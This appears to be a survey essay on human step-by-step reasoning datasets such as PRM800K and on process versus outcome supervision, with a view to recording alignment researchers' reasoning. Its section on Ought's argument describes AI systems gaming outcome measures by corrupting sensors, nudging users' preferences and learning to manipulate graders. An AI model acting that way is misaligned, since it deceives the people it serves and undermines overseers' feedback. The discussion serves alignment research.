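# Datasets of Human Reasoning Steps, and What They Imply for Recording Alignment Researchers' Reasoning

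## What it means to record reasoning step by step

A dataset of human reasoning steps contains reasoning that people have judged, divided up or written down one step at a time, usually for training language models. A step is any piece of reasoning small enough for a person to judge or write down on its own, such as one line of a mathematics solution. The best-known projects are PRM800K, for which OpenAI had people judge 800,000 steps of mathematics solutions; experiments by the research organisation Ought on how people divide a problem; and the Visible Thoughts Project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which paid writers to record their thinking.

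The same methods could apply to AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers already publish papers that models can train on. Whether a step-by-step record would add anything depends on how much those papers leave out.

### What a finished paper omits

The biologist Peter Medawar made this complaint in a 1964 BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* He answered yes, because he thought the standard format misrepresents how scientists think, not because he thought papers misreport facts. The format presents scientists as gathering results without expectations and only afterwards asking what they mean. In practice, he argued, scientists start every experiment with an expectation, which they use to decide which observations matter and which methods to use. They arrive at hypotheses by guesswork, then use logic to test them. Howitt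 and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*, take his main concern to be that the format leaves authors no room to discuss the thinking that led to the experiments.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that models trained on papers miss two kinds of knowledge: tacit knowledge (which published protocols need undocumented adjustments, which result looks too clean) and failure knowledge (what people tried and gave up). They conclude that a corpus of successes cannot teach a model when to abandon a hypothesis. Their best evidence comes from chemistry, where Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses and it then chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. They also cite simulated discovery tasks in which language models extended known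 results but missed anomalies that should have ruled out a hypothesis. This is consistent with their conclusion but doesn't prove it, since a model could miss anomalies for other reasons. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) uses the term "storytelling tax" for what is lost when branching research is published as a single line of work, which leaves other groups to repeat the same dead ends.

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, measured part of the gap. Many machine learning papers come with a code repository that keeps a dated history of changes. The team used a language model to group the changes for 599 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, into 13,271 research decisions, such as trying a new component or adding a comparison. By the model's count, the researchers behind the papers dropped 11.5%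 of these decisions outright and replaced another 12.1%. The real share of discarded ideas is probably higher, because a repository doesn't record ideas that researchers reject before writing any code.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn anything from a project's decision history that it could not learn from the finished paper. One model distilled general advice from 19 projects, and a second model used the advice to guess the next decision in 134 other projects after seeing only the first one, two or three decisions. A judge model scored each guess from 0 to 4 by how closely it resembled what the researchers did next. Averaged over those three conditions, the guesser scored 1.33 with no advice, 1.33 with advice drawn from finished papers and 1.62 with advice drawn from decision histories. When they shuffled the order of decisions within each project before distilling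 the advice, the score fell to 1.35, so nearly all of the gain came from the order of the decisions. I would not put much weight on the size of the effect, because 1.62 out of 4 is low and resembling the researchers is only good if they chose well.

A repository also doesn't contain a researcher's reasons, which someone has to record while the researcher works. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) describes a proprietary dataset of scientists' interventions while they worked with an AI research system, and attributes its value to "negative knowledge", such as rejected ideas, failed searches and reasons to stop. Current agents seem to have too little of this knowledge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents worked on the research questions of two papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers found the agents' candidate hypotheses similar to their own first approaches.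 But the agents settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the study set a 48-hour exploration period before any writing. This could be because the agents had too little exposure to how people decide, though the study did not test that explanation.

### Three kinds of record

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to tell whether a statement is false. The probe gets 95% right on a test set. Does it detect falsehood, or something that merely goes along with falsehood in this test set? (The example and its numbers are invented.)

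A *step judgment* is a person's verdict on a step that someone else, usually a model, wrote. Here a model writes four steps and a person marks each one:

1. The false statements in the test set are longer than the true ones. (Correct)
2. A classifier that sees only length gets 93% right. (Correct)
3. So length could account for most of the probe's score. (Correct)
4. So the probe detects length. (Incorrect)

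With enough verdicts like these, a model can learn to check reasoning, for example to recognize that step 4 goes beyond what step 3 supports. It would learn much less about why anyone thought to examine length.

A *decomposition record* preserves how people split a question into subquestions and combined the answers. The same researcher might write:

- Apart from truth, how do the true and false statements differ?
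- How well does a classifier do with each of those differences alone?
- How well does the probe do on true and false statements matched for all of them?

Three people could each take one subquestion, as long as those working on the later subquestions receive the list of differences. The record ends with a rule for combining the answers: if the probe's accuracy drops to chance on the matched statements, it was detecting one of the differences. The record can be used to teach a model to divide work, but it includes only the plan the researcher chose, not the plans they rejected.

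A *thought record* is text or speech in which a person sets down their own thinking while doing the task:

> 95% looks too good. The last time I saw a number like that, it came from a formatting leak. I'll read twenty examples before running anything. OK, the false ones are all longer, because we made them by adding a wrong clause to a true sentence. Rebuilding the set would take a week. Matching on length takes an hour and I'd learn almost as much, so I'll do that. I was going to try the probe on another layer, but that can't separate the two explanations, so I'll drop it.

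The record includes what the writer suspected and where that suspicion came from, a choice between spending a week and spending an hour, and an idea the writer dropped, with the reason. The eventual paper would probably include one sentence about the length-matched control. A model trained on many records like this could learn to think like the writer, or at least to write like someone who thinks that way.

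Thought records are also incomplete. Bisht and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that an expert can recognise that a curve looks wrong without being able to fully explain how. If Polanyi was right, some of the skill will be missing from the record, however diligent the writer.

### Supervising outcomes and supervising process

A developer training on such records has to decide what to reward. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. Developers often train a separate reward model to supply this feedback. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution by whether its result is right, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

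*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), which introduced PRM800K, explains the appeal of step feedback in terms of credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so labeling a whole attempt "wrong" gives the model little information and leaves it to work out where the mistake is, whereas a step label gives the location.

Outcome supervision can also reward bad reasoning, because it checks only the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. Asked how many masks he uses every two days, a model correctly computed six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got 12, which is the right answer.

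The same study compared the two approaches on grade-school problems. One model learned from its own sampled solutions, filtered for a correct final answer, and another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong at similar rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among the problems each answered correctly, the outcome-trained model had made a mistake in its reasoning 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model that imitated people. The outcome method needed only one to four tokens (word fragments) of human labelling per problem, while the written solutions took hundreds.

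That makes outcome labels the easier choice when only the answer matters and someone can check it. Uesato and colleagues recommend process feedback where no reliable and complete measure of success exists. They also found that an ORM's predictions matched human step labels more often (85%) than they matched the outcome labels it was trained on (77%), which suggests that outcome training can teach some step checking without step labels. In mathematics, though, a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, so they warn against expecting the same result in other fields. Research arguments lack this safeguard because they can persuade readers and still be wrong.

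### Factored cognition

Feedback on individual steps presupposes that each step makes sense on its own. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for the hope that hard thinking can be divided this way. The idea is to find mechanisms that break sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", so that each contributor can work with little context and without knowing the big picture.

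Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but runs so fast that its answer arrives at once. You could answer more questions this way than you could alone. If each copy can do the same, there can be 10,000 helpers at the second level and a million at the third. The open question is which problems such a tree could solve and which it could not solve at any size.

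Ought wanted to apply machine learning to deliberation, so it needed training data that captured deliberation. The only concrete way it knew to get this data was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model could imitate those actions, and a program could then apply the model repeatedly, at a scale where hiring people would be impractical. This is a central part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, an approach to alignment by the researcher Paul Christiano.

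This approach is weakest at choosing subquestions. In the probe example, nobody would ask about length before reading some of the statements. If a good next question usually depends on what the asker has just understood, then choosing the subquestions is much of the work, and helpers with 15 minutes and no context would struggle to do it.

### The argument of "Supervise process, not outcomes"

Ought's "Supervise process, not outcomes" (2022) argues for this programme on safety grounds. It places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based systems, which are built from task decompositions that people understand and have their reasoning steps supervised, to outcome-based systems, which developers optimise end to end for final results. The argument for process-based systems has four premises.

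1. Process-based systems help with tasks that lack outcome data. Ought lists multi-decade forecasting, policy, planning and alignment research. Developers can quickly measure whether a video holds people's attention, and they cannot wait thirty years to score a forecast, so outcome training favours the wrong skills.
2. Process-based systems avoid the gaming of outcome measures. Every practical measure is a proxy, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the sensors or institutions behind the measure than to do the task. If people approve each component because they understand its role, no such score drives the system.
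3. Both approaches tend to lock in once established, and outcome-based optimisation does so more strongly.
4. Which approach the most powerful systems will use was, in 2022, still undecided.

Ought concludes that people should push for process-based training early, while the choice is open.

The premise about gaming has been disputed in the most detail. Uesato and colleagues support it with the example of an assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction, which earns more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, later changes in their preferences do not affect that action's reward, so training does not favour the nudging.

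*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a critical reply mostly to a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, argues that the pitch confuses a plan, to grade the steps a system prints out, with a hope that nothing else important happens between the printouts. The reply accepts that grading steps in isolation removes one way training could reinforce power-seeking, but it expects the system to learn explanations that manipulate the graders and sees no guarantee against unintended goals. The author would worry less about betrayal if the system could do very little hidden computation between steps, which is closer to Ought's version, but would then doubt that it could do much useful work. The safety case therefore depends on how much computation the system can do between recorded steps.

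Lock-in is the weakest premise. Ought suggests that an advanced process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that blur the roles of its components. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, asked why the system's maintainers would build in such a rule when they would face strong pressure to optimise for results. Ought also concedes that the pull towards process looks much narrower than the pull towards outcomes. These objections don't affect the premise that outcome data is missing, which is the one a dataset of alignment research mainly needs. If nobody can score a research direction for years, feedback has to come from something that can be assessed before then.

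### Why imitate researchers, and what imitation needs

Besides grading steps, developers can train a model to imitate the human process. Ought's motive for this is practical, since a model that imitates a competent person for 15 minutes at a time can be run many thousands of times. There is also a safety motive. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* considers a system trained almost entirely by imitating human text, with a very small share of reinforcement learning. It mostly accepts that such a system would plan ahead only with means and ends typical of humans, which don't include launching a coup against humanity, but it is highly sceptical that this kind of training could produce transformative AI.

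For a model to learn this sort of imitation, the record must show the choices the researcher made, the options they rejected, and what they knew at the time. It must also preserve order, since the shuffled histories were of little use. The gaps between entries must be small enough for a model to learn how one thought led to the next. The people recorded should be good at the work, since a model will copy their bad habits as readily as their good ones. *Metacognitive Steering* adds that the problems should be ones whose answers are not already in the training corpus.

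Similar text does not guarantee similar reasoning. Uesato and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before an answer, need not represent the computation inside the network.

### Cost, quality and generalization

One of three tests for any dataset of reasoning steps is how much money and expert time each usable step takes, including the work that the organisers throw away. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their annotations, because the annotators disagreed too often with other annotators or the problems were ambiguous, and kept 9,856 step labels.

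Quality is easiest to measure for step judgments. Organisers can compare labelers with gold labels, which are reference verdicts set by researchers, or with each other. Raw agreement can flatter. If two people each mark 90% of steps correct at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two labelers who agree on 90% of steps in that situation score only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Disagreement can be large even on grade-school arithmetic. The 19.8% rate of faulty reasoning above becomes 7.9% if both raters must see a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough. For thought records, the important questions are how much the writer left out and whether writing changed the thinking. Agreement is the wrong measure for these records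 because two good researchers may think differently about the same problem.

Generalization means that a model trained on the data does better on problems outside it, whether of the same kind, harder, or from another subject. The model must be compared with one trained on data that is cheaper to collect, such as final answers or finished papers, because otherwise a gain could come from the extra text alone.

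## PRM800K: 800,000 human judgments on steps of mathematics solutions

OpenAI collected PRM800K to repeat a comparison that DeepMind researchers had made in 2022, this time with harder problems and far more data. That study had given developers little reason to pay for step judgments if they only wanted correct answers.

### The DeepMind study

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with human-written solutions. They showed annotators a problem, its reference solution and a model's attempt, and asked for the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that states something false or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers counted every step before the mistake as correct, and the mistake and every step after it as incorrect, so 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 labels.

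To qualify as an annotator, a candidate had to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. All four were solutions on which three of the researchers agreed. Only 21 of 91 candidates joined the pool. The researchers later dropped four of the 21 because those four agreed with other annotators less than 75% of the time, and a manual check showed that they were usually wrong when they disagreed.

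The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly inflated, since the researchers had screened annotators on the same problems. For the evaluation, annotators decided whether a solution with a correct final answer contained any mistake. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were sound, so two people would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. The task is also harder, because a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer can be subtle, while a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake. Judging a research argument is probably closer to the second task, because nobody can tell the judge that the conclusion is wrong.

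The step labels barely improved the final answers. When a reward model helped choose among 96 sampled solutions, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM. Among solutions with right answers, 4.4% had a mistake in the reasoning with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, a difference well within the disagreement between raters. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the annotated set was so small that the researchers started the PRM from the ORM's weights, which were already trained on outcomes. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset, the PRM did slightly worse than the ORM (67.7% error against 65.4%).

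### What OpenAI's labelers judged

Lightman and colleagues changed three things. They used a stronger base model, GPT-4. They took their problems from MATH, which was much harder than GSM8K for most models of the time. They also collected about 80 times as many step labels.

One model, called the generator, wrote all the solutions. To make it, the team trained GPT-4 first on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on model-written solutions that had correct answers and were laid out one step per line. This last round only taught the model the format, so that software could split each solution into steps.

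Labelers saw the problem, the solution and the correct final answer. Unlike DeepMind's annotators, they did not see a worked reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one route. The labelers rated each step +1 (positive), 0 (neutral) or −1 (negative).

The paper defines "neutral" in two different ways. In the main text, a neutral label means the step is ambiguous. It may be subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress, and any other step is negative. A subtly misleading step would therefore be neutral by the first definition but probably negative by the second. OpenAI's public repository for the dataset uses the second definition, describing a step rated 0 as one that isn't incorrect but makes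 no progress.

Under the labeling instructions, ratings depend on more than correctness. A true statement should get −1 if checking it would take paper and pencil, because the solution has not explained it well enough. A step should get +1 only if a labeler can verify it within about 30 seconds. A step in the wrong direction can still get +1 if a smart person might reasonably try it and it isn't an obvious dead end.

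Labelers also need judgment to choose between +1 and 0. Suppose the task is to find the last digit of 2 to the power 10,000, and the model starts listing powers of two: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The first few lines help because they reveal a repeating pattern in the last digit, but after a while, listing more doesn't help. Under the instructions, labelers should switch from +1 to 0 somewhere between the sixth and the tenth power, at a point they choose. Their decision is recorded as a single digit, without the thinking behind it. Researchers constantly make larger versions of this decision when they judge whether to stop gathering cases and look for the rule.

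### From alternative steps to convincing wrong answers

OpenAI collected the labels in two phases. In phase 1, the model proposed several alternatives for each step and the labeler rated them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none were positive. If every alternative was negative, labelers could write a step themselves.

This worked badly because many alternatives repeated each other and labelers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. Some solutions had long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress, while others had so many negative steps that a person had to keep intervening. Phase 1 supplied only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

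In phase 2, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeler stopped at the first negative step. This phase had ten rounds, which the paper calls generations. In each round, the team sampled many solutions per problem, discarded most of those with a correct final answer, and ranked the rest with its best PRM so far. It gave labelers the wrong solutions that the PRM rated highest, then retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round.

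Lightman and colleagues call these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. Since the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and since the PRM gave the solution a high score, it must have missed that step. A label there corrects a known error in the model. (Automatic answer checking occasionally fails, so a few correct solutions slipped through.)

The change reduced the share of solutions ending in a correct answer from 85.1% in phase 1 to 13.2% in phase 2. The share of correct steps still rose, from 58.6% to 74.1%, because a convincing wrong solution tends to contain several correct steps before the wrong one.

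Stopping at the first error saves labor, and the researchers also wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision. Under this rule, step labels add only the location of the first mistake to what an outcome label provides. Without an answer key, both kinds of label take a human judge a similar amount of work, because the only way to establish that a solution is wrong is to find a mistake in it. The researchers expect easy-to-check answers to become rarer in more complex domains. If that is right, judging steps as well as outcomes would add less work in alignment research than in mathematics, because a reviewer who rejects an argument has usually found the faulty step already and only needs to mark it.

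### One labeled solution

The repository includes one annotated example from phase 2. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The generator wrote sixteen steps, and the labeler rated the first three:

1. The model restates the goal, to find the largest integer that divides both numbers. (0)
2. It suggests factoring both numbers into primes and looking for the common ones. (0)
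3. It claims that $200{,}000 = 2^5 \cdot 10^4 = 2^9 \cdot 5^4$. (−1)

Step 3 is wrong because $2^5 \cdot 10^4$ is 320,000, not 200,000, which factors as $2^6 \cdot 5^5$. The model then correctly factored 20!, in which 2 appears eighteen times and 5 four times, and took the lower power of each prime. Because of the earlier error, this gave $2^9 \cdot 5^4 = 320{,}000$ instead of $2^6 \cdot 5^4 = 40{,}000$. The remaining thirteen steps have no labels, although most of the work in them is sound.

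The labeler also rated four alternatives to step 3. One repeated the same arithmetic mistake and got −1. The other three, including a suggestion to use a factor tree, were correct but did not advance the solution, and got 0. Altogether the labeler gave seven ratings, none of them positive, in 278 seconds.

The record includes no reason for the −1. The labeler might have multiplied out $2^5 \cdot 10^4$, or noticed that the answer is larger than one of the two numbers it is supposed to divide. The second check is quick and works on many similar problems, so it would be worth teaching. But the labeler had nowhere to record a reason, and a model trained on the label would have to learn the check without being shown it.

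The example also shows that the selection was imperfect. The team's PRM had already scored this solution at about 1%, so it was hardly convincing, and the label probably did little to improve the PRM. One of the wrong solutions to a problem always ranks highest, even when none is convincing, which may be how this one reached a labeler.

### Counts and quality control

The full release has 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training the reward model, the researchers removed the labels collected for quality control and those from solutions that labelers could not finish, about a quarter of the total. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

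The researchers created gold labels for the quality-control questions by marking which steps a person could reasonably call incorrect. Before phase 2, every labeler answered 30 of these questions, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with the gold labels at least 75% of the time. Each generation then included another 10 to 20 quality-control problems at random points. The team used the results to remove labelers whose work had declined too much and to write teaching material on common mistakes.

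These checks were designed to catch people who miss errors, and someone who approved every step would have failed them. They were less suited to catching disagreement over whether a step deserves +1 or 0. The 75% threshold is also fairly permissive, since a labeler could disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the gold labels and still qualify. Lightman and colleagues do not report how often two labelers agreed, so DeepMind's smaller study, which reports a kappa, is a better source on how far people agree about steps.

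### How the reward models score a solution

The PRM reads a solution and, at the end of each step, predicts which label a person would give. The researchers counted neutral as positive and multiplied the resulting probabilities:

$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is acceptable, $n$ is the number of steps, and $S$ estimates the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes. Take ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each. The score is 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25, so a single doubtful step can sink a solution. The product also penalizes length: twenty steps at 0.98 score only 0.67. (These numbers are invented.)

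The ORM learns to predict whether a solution's final answer matches the known one. A program makes this comparison for each training solution, and training uses no step labels. The ORM's score for a solution is its prediction at the last token.

The researchers compared the two using best-of-N. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, a reward model scores them all, and the researchers check the final answer of the highest-scoring one. A better reward model picks a correct solution more often. Their baseline was majority voting, which takes the most common final answer without using a reward model.

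The generator correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° in about one of every thousand attempts, so 1,860 attempts would include around two correct solutions. The PRM ranked a correct one first. Majority voting would be unlikely to select the right answer because it appears so rarely. The researchers chose this example to showcase the PRM, and they also print incorrect solutions whose errors it missed. One of these counts five ways to exchange a ball of the same color but overlooks that the second player has two such balls to choose from.

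### Results

The team set aside 500 MATH problems for the main test. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. Changing how the PRM's score was computed made little difference. Treating neutral labels as negative gave 77.4%, and using the lowest step probability instead of the product gave 77.6%. The two definitions of "neutral" therefore probably had little effect on this result.

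The PRM was also more reliable when choosing among many solutions. When the researchers divided the problems into fifths by difficulty, it beat the ORM in every fifth. On the easiest fifth, the ORM got slightly worse as it had more solutions to choose from, while the PRM did not. This happened because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM mistakenly scores highly.

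The researchers also tried recent exams, which had come out after they compiled the model's pretraining data, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

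AP exams are American school exams at first-year university level, and the AMC is a mathematics competition. The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows of its table add up to 234. The total is probably 234, because weighting the PRM's four scores by the counts in the table reproduces its overall score of 72.9%.

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including two in subjects for which it had no step labels. The margins were small in absolute terms, though, and on AP Physics it beat majority voting by two questions. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it only on the competition problems, so part of the PRM's lead over the ORM reflects how poorly outcome training carried over to the AP exams.

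It is unclear how much of the main result comes from step labels, because the two large reward models had very different training data. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set roughly ten times larger than the PRM's, while the PRM learned from solutions the team picked because they were hard to judge. Adding PRM800K's solutions to the ORM's data did not help.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* also made a cleaner comparison, which required different labels on the same solutions. Human labels were too expensive, so it used the large PRM as the labeler. It trained small reward models on solutions from a small generator, starting from base models that had used about 200 times less computing power than GPT-4. One reward model was trained on the large PRM's labels for each step, another on its label for the whole solution, and a third on whether the final answer was correct.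 Step labels did best at every amount of data. The large PRM's whole-solution labels came second, ahead of answer checking, presumably because the PRM rejects solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

This experiment isolates the effect of step labels, but no person did the labeling. A student model learned more from a teacher model's step labels than from the same teacher's verdicts on whole solutions. Human labels contain different mistakes, so the advantage could be larger or smaller with them.

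Lightman and colleagues use the same experiment to explain why DeepMind found almost no advantage for process supervision. In their data, a small amount of process supervision gave results similar to a large amount of outcome supervision, and the process-trained models did better only with more labels. This fits DeepMind's result well, since that study used 9,856 labels. But the explanation came after the fact, and the two studies also differ in their base models and the difficulty of their problems, which could also explain the different results.

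The researchers also claim a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, and in this study the method they consider safer also performed better. The claim goes beyond the experiment because they never trained the generator on the PRM's scores. The study therefore contains no evidence about whether a model trained that way would reason more honestly, or would learn to write steps that merely get high scores from the PRM. They did show that a model can learn from people to recognize good solutions among many bad ones.

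### Choosing what people label

Active learning means choosing to label the examples that the current model would learn most from. Phase 2 used it, but the team couldn't afford to repeat the collection of human labels without it to measure the gain. They instead estimated the gain by again using the large PRM as the labeler.

The researchers first trained a small reward model, the selector, on one solution per problem. The selector then scored 1,000 solutions for each problem. Of the solutions sent for labeling, 80% were the wrong ones that the selector rated highest, and 20% were the highest-rated of the rest, right or wrong. The second group kept the data from being almost all wrong solutions. The researchers compared the slopes of the learning curves for this method and random selection, and estimated that this method needed 2.6 times fewer labels for the same performance.

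The 2.6-fold figure is an uncertain guide for planning a dataset of human judgments, because it comes from a model's labels. A convincing wrong solution is, by construction, harder to judge than a random one, so a person might take longer over it or misjudge it more often, and either would reduce the saving. The experiment also used one fixed selector, whereas the human collection retrained its PRM after every generation. When the researchers retrained the selector in the small-scale version, training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting models were no better.

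The method also depends on an answer key, because the team found convincing wrong solutions automatically by having a program check the final answers. Alignment research has no such program. A project could still show reviewers the arguments that a model rates highly, but no one would know in advance that each one contains a mistake, so reviewers would spend more of their time confirming sound work.

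### An estimate of the labor

Lightman and colleagues do not report an average labeling time or a price. They describe the data collection as expensive and thank Scale, a data-labeling company. DeepMind's policy was to pay annotators at least the local living wage, but its paper gives no rates either.

If the 278 seconds for the repository's example were typical, all 101,599 solutions would take roughly 7,850 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. But there is no reason to think the example is typical. It has seven ratings, while the average solution has almost eleven. Scaling by ratings, at 40 seconds each, gives about 12,000 hours. Under the instructions, verifying a good step should take at most about 30 seconds. If every rating took that long, the total would be about 9,000 hours.

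All three figures are similar, though each rests on only a single record or a guideline. The released files contain the time spent on every solution, so anyone could calculate the true average from them.

At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, 7,850 hours would cost about $196,000, or roughly 25 cents for each of the 800,000 usable labels. This estimate excludes the labeling company's margin and the researchers' own time, some of which went into writing the gold labels and two sets of instructions. It also assumes that the labelers can check school and competition mathematics. An alignment researcher's hour costs more, and a step in a research argument would rarely take only 30 seconds to verify.

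Developers have since found ways to avoid most of this expense in mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) recounts that later PRMs learned from automatic rollouts, in which a model continues a solution from a given step many times and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes newer work that trains step checkers with formal verification tools. Both approaches need something a program can check, so they do little for fields where only people can judge the reasoning.

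### Who wrote the steps

PRM800K's main limitation for teaching a model how researchers think is that a model wrote nearly every step in it, and people rated the steps. The dataset records how people check reasoning, but contains almost nothing about how they would have solved the problems themselves, such as which approach they would have tried first or what would have made them give one up.

Labelers wrote steps only in phase 1, where they could add one after rejecting all the model's alternatives. Phase 1 makes up about 5% of the labels, so human-written steps must be a tiny part of the dataset.

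The ratings do contain some information about human strategy. A +1 can mean that a smart person might try this step, even if it leads nowhere, and with enough such ratings a reward model could learn which steps are promising. But it can only rate steps that the generator produced. In the greatest-common-factor example, the labeler saw five candidates for the third step, and none deserved a +1. A person solving the problem would have written $2^6 \cdot 5^5$.

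Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran into the same limit when they initially asked annotators to correct the mistaken step as well as find it. They could not explain the task precisely enough. Some annotators wrote the result of a calculation before the calculation itself, which is hard for a language model to learn from because it must then produce the result before working it out. Others stayed too close to the reference solution, even when the model had been following a different, valid approach. Agreement between written corrections was also hard to measure, unlike agreement between labels.

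## Whether step labels carry over to other subjects and harder problems

The reward model trained on PRM800K kept its lead on chemistry and physics exams, but those subjects involve a lot of calculation, while arguments in alignment research often involve none.

Later studies found that step labels from mathematics help somewhat in physics and chemistry but hardly at all in law or philosophy. On harder problems, PRMs miss more of the errors, and experts take far longer to label each step and agree less about which step is wrong.

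### Law, philosophy and biology

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematical PRMs on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They drew 150 questions per subject from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, dropped 41 duplicates, and had a small general-purpose model write many solutions to each question. They then took a vote over the solutions' final answers, weighting each solution by the PRM's score for its lowest-scoring step. If the scores contain no information, the weighted vote gives about the same result as a plain majority vote. The gain over majority voting therefore shows how well a PRM tells good solutions from bad ones in that subject.

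One of the PRMs came from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had trained it on PRM800K. Another, Math-Shepherd, had learned from automatic labels. These are the results for eight of the subjects with 16 solutions per question, with gains in percentage points:

| Subject | Majority vote | Gain, PRM800K-trained | Gain, Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +1.73 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | +3.34 |
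| Chemistry | 58.67% | +2.00 | +1.46 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | +0.67 | −0.13 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +1.31 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | −0.13 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.31 | 0.00 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +0.67 |

In mathematics the PRM800K-trained model gained about seven questions out of 150. In law it gained half a question out of 145. Even the gains in physics and chemistry amount to only three to five questions, so they are suggestive at best. (The paper's abstract credits the Qwen model with a 1.3% gain in law, which is Math-Shepherd's figure in the table. Either number is small.)

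On subjects outside mathematics, even related ones such as physics, the mathematical PRMs did no better than majority voting when they were used to pick a single best solution instead of to weight a vote. OpenAI's PRM had done better on its science exams, possibly because it was built on GPT-4, which covered many more subjects than a small model specialised in mathematics. A PRM can't detect false statements about contract law if its base model never learned the subject.

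Zeng and colleagues then produced step labels for all 14 subjects without human labelers. The small model wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions, and a larger model looked for the first bad step, using definitions adapted from OpenAI's labeling instructions. This gave 487,380 labeled steps on 84,098 solutions. The team took a PRM already trained on PRM800K and trained it further on these labels. The resulting model, VersaPRM, beat majority voting in law by 7.9%. It also helped slightly in law when DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, wrote the solutions.

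Familiarity with the question format does not explain the improvement. The team trained one PRM on only the mathematics part of the new data and another on an equally large random mix of subjects. The second PRM did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics.

The team also trained a version of VersaPRM from a plain language model, without PRM800K's human labels. It was worse at mathematics than the version trained on PRM800K first, but about equally good in the other subjects. In this experiment, 800,000 human judgments on mathematics added almost nothing in the other subjects once the model had labels from those subjects. No other study discussed here repeats the test.

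The automatic labels came from a model that was given the correct answer to every question, which a research project could not provide. In a hand check of 90 solutions, the researchers agreed with 83% of the model's "no mistakes" verdicts and 70% of its "mistake" verdicts. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions from the prompt, agreement with the "no mistakes" verdicts fell to 7%. They removed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

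### Getting more out of fewer labels

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used PRM800K in a way that carried over better. Their model, ThinkPRM, writes out a check of each step before giving a verdict, whereas an ordinary PRM is a classifier that only outputs a score.

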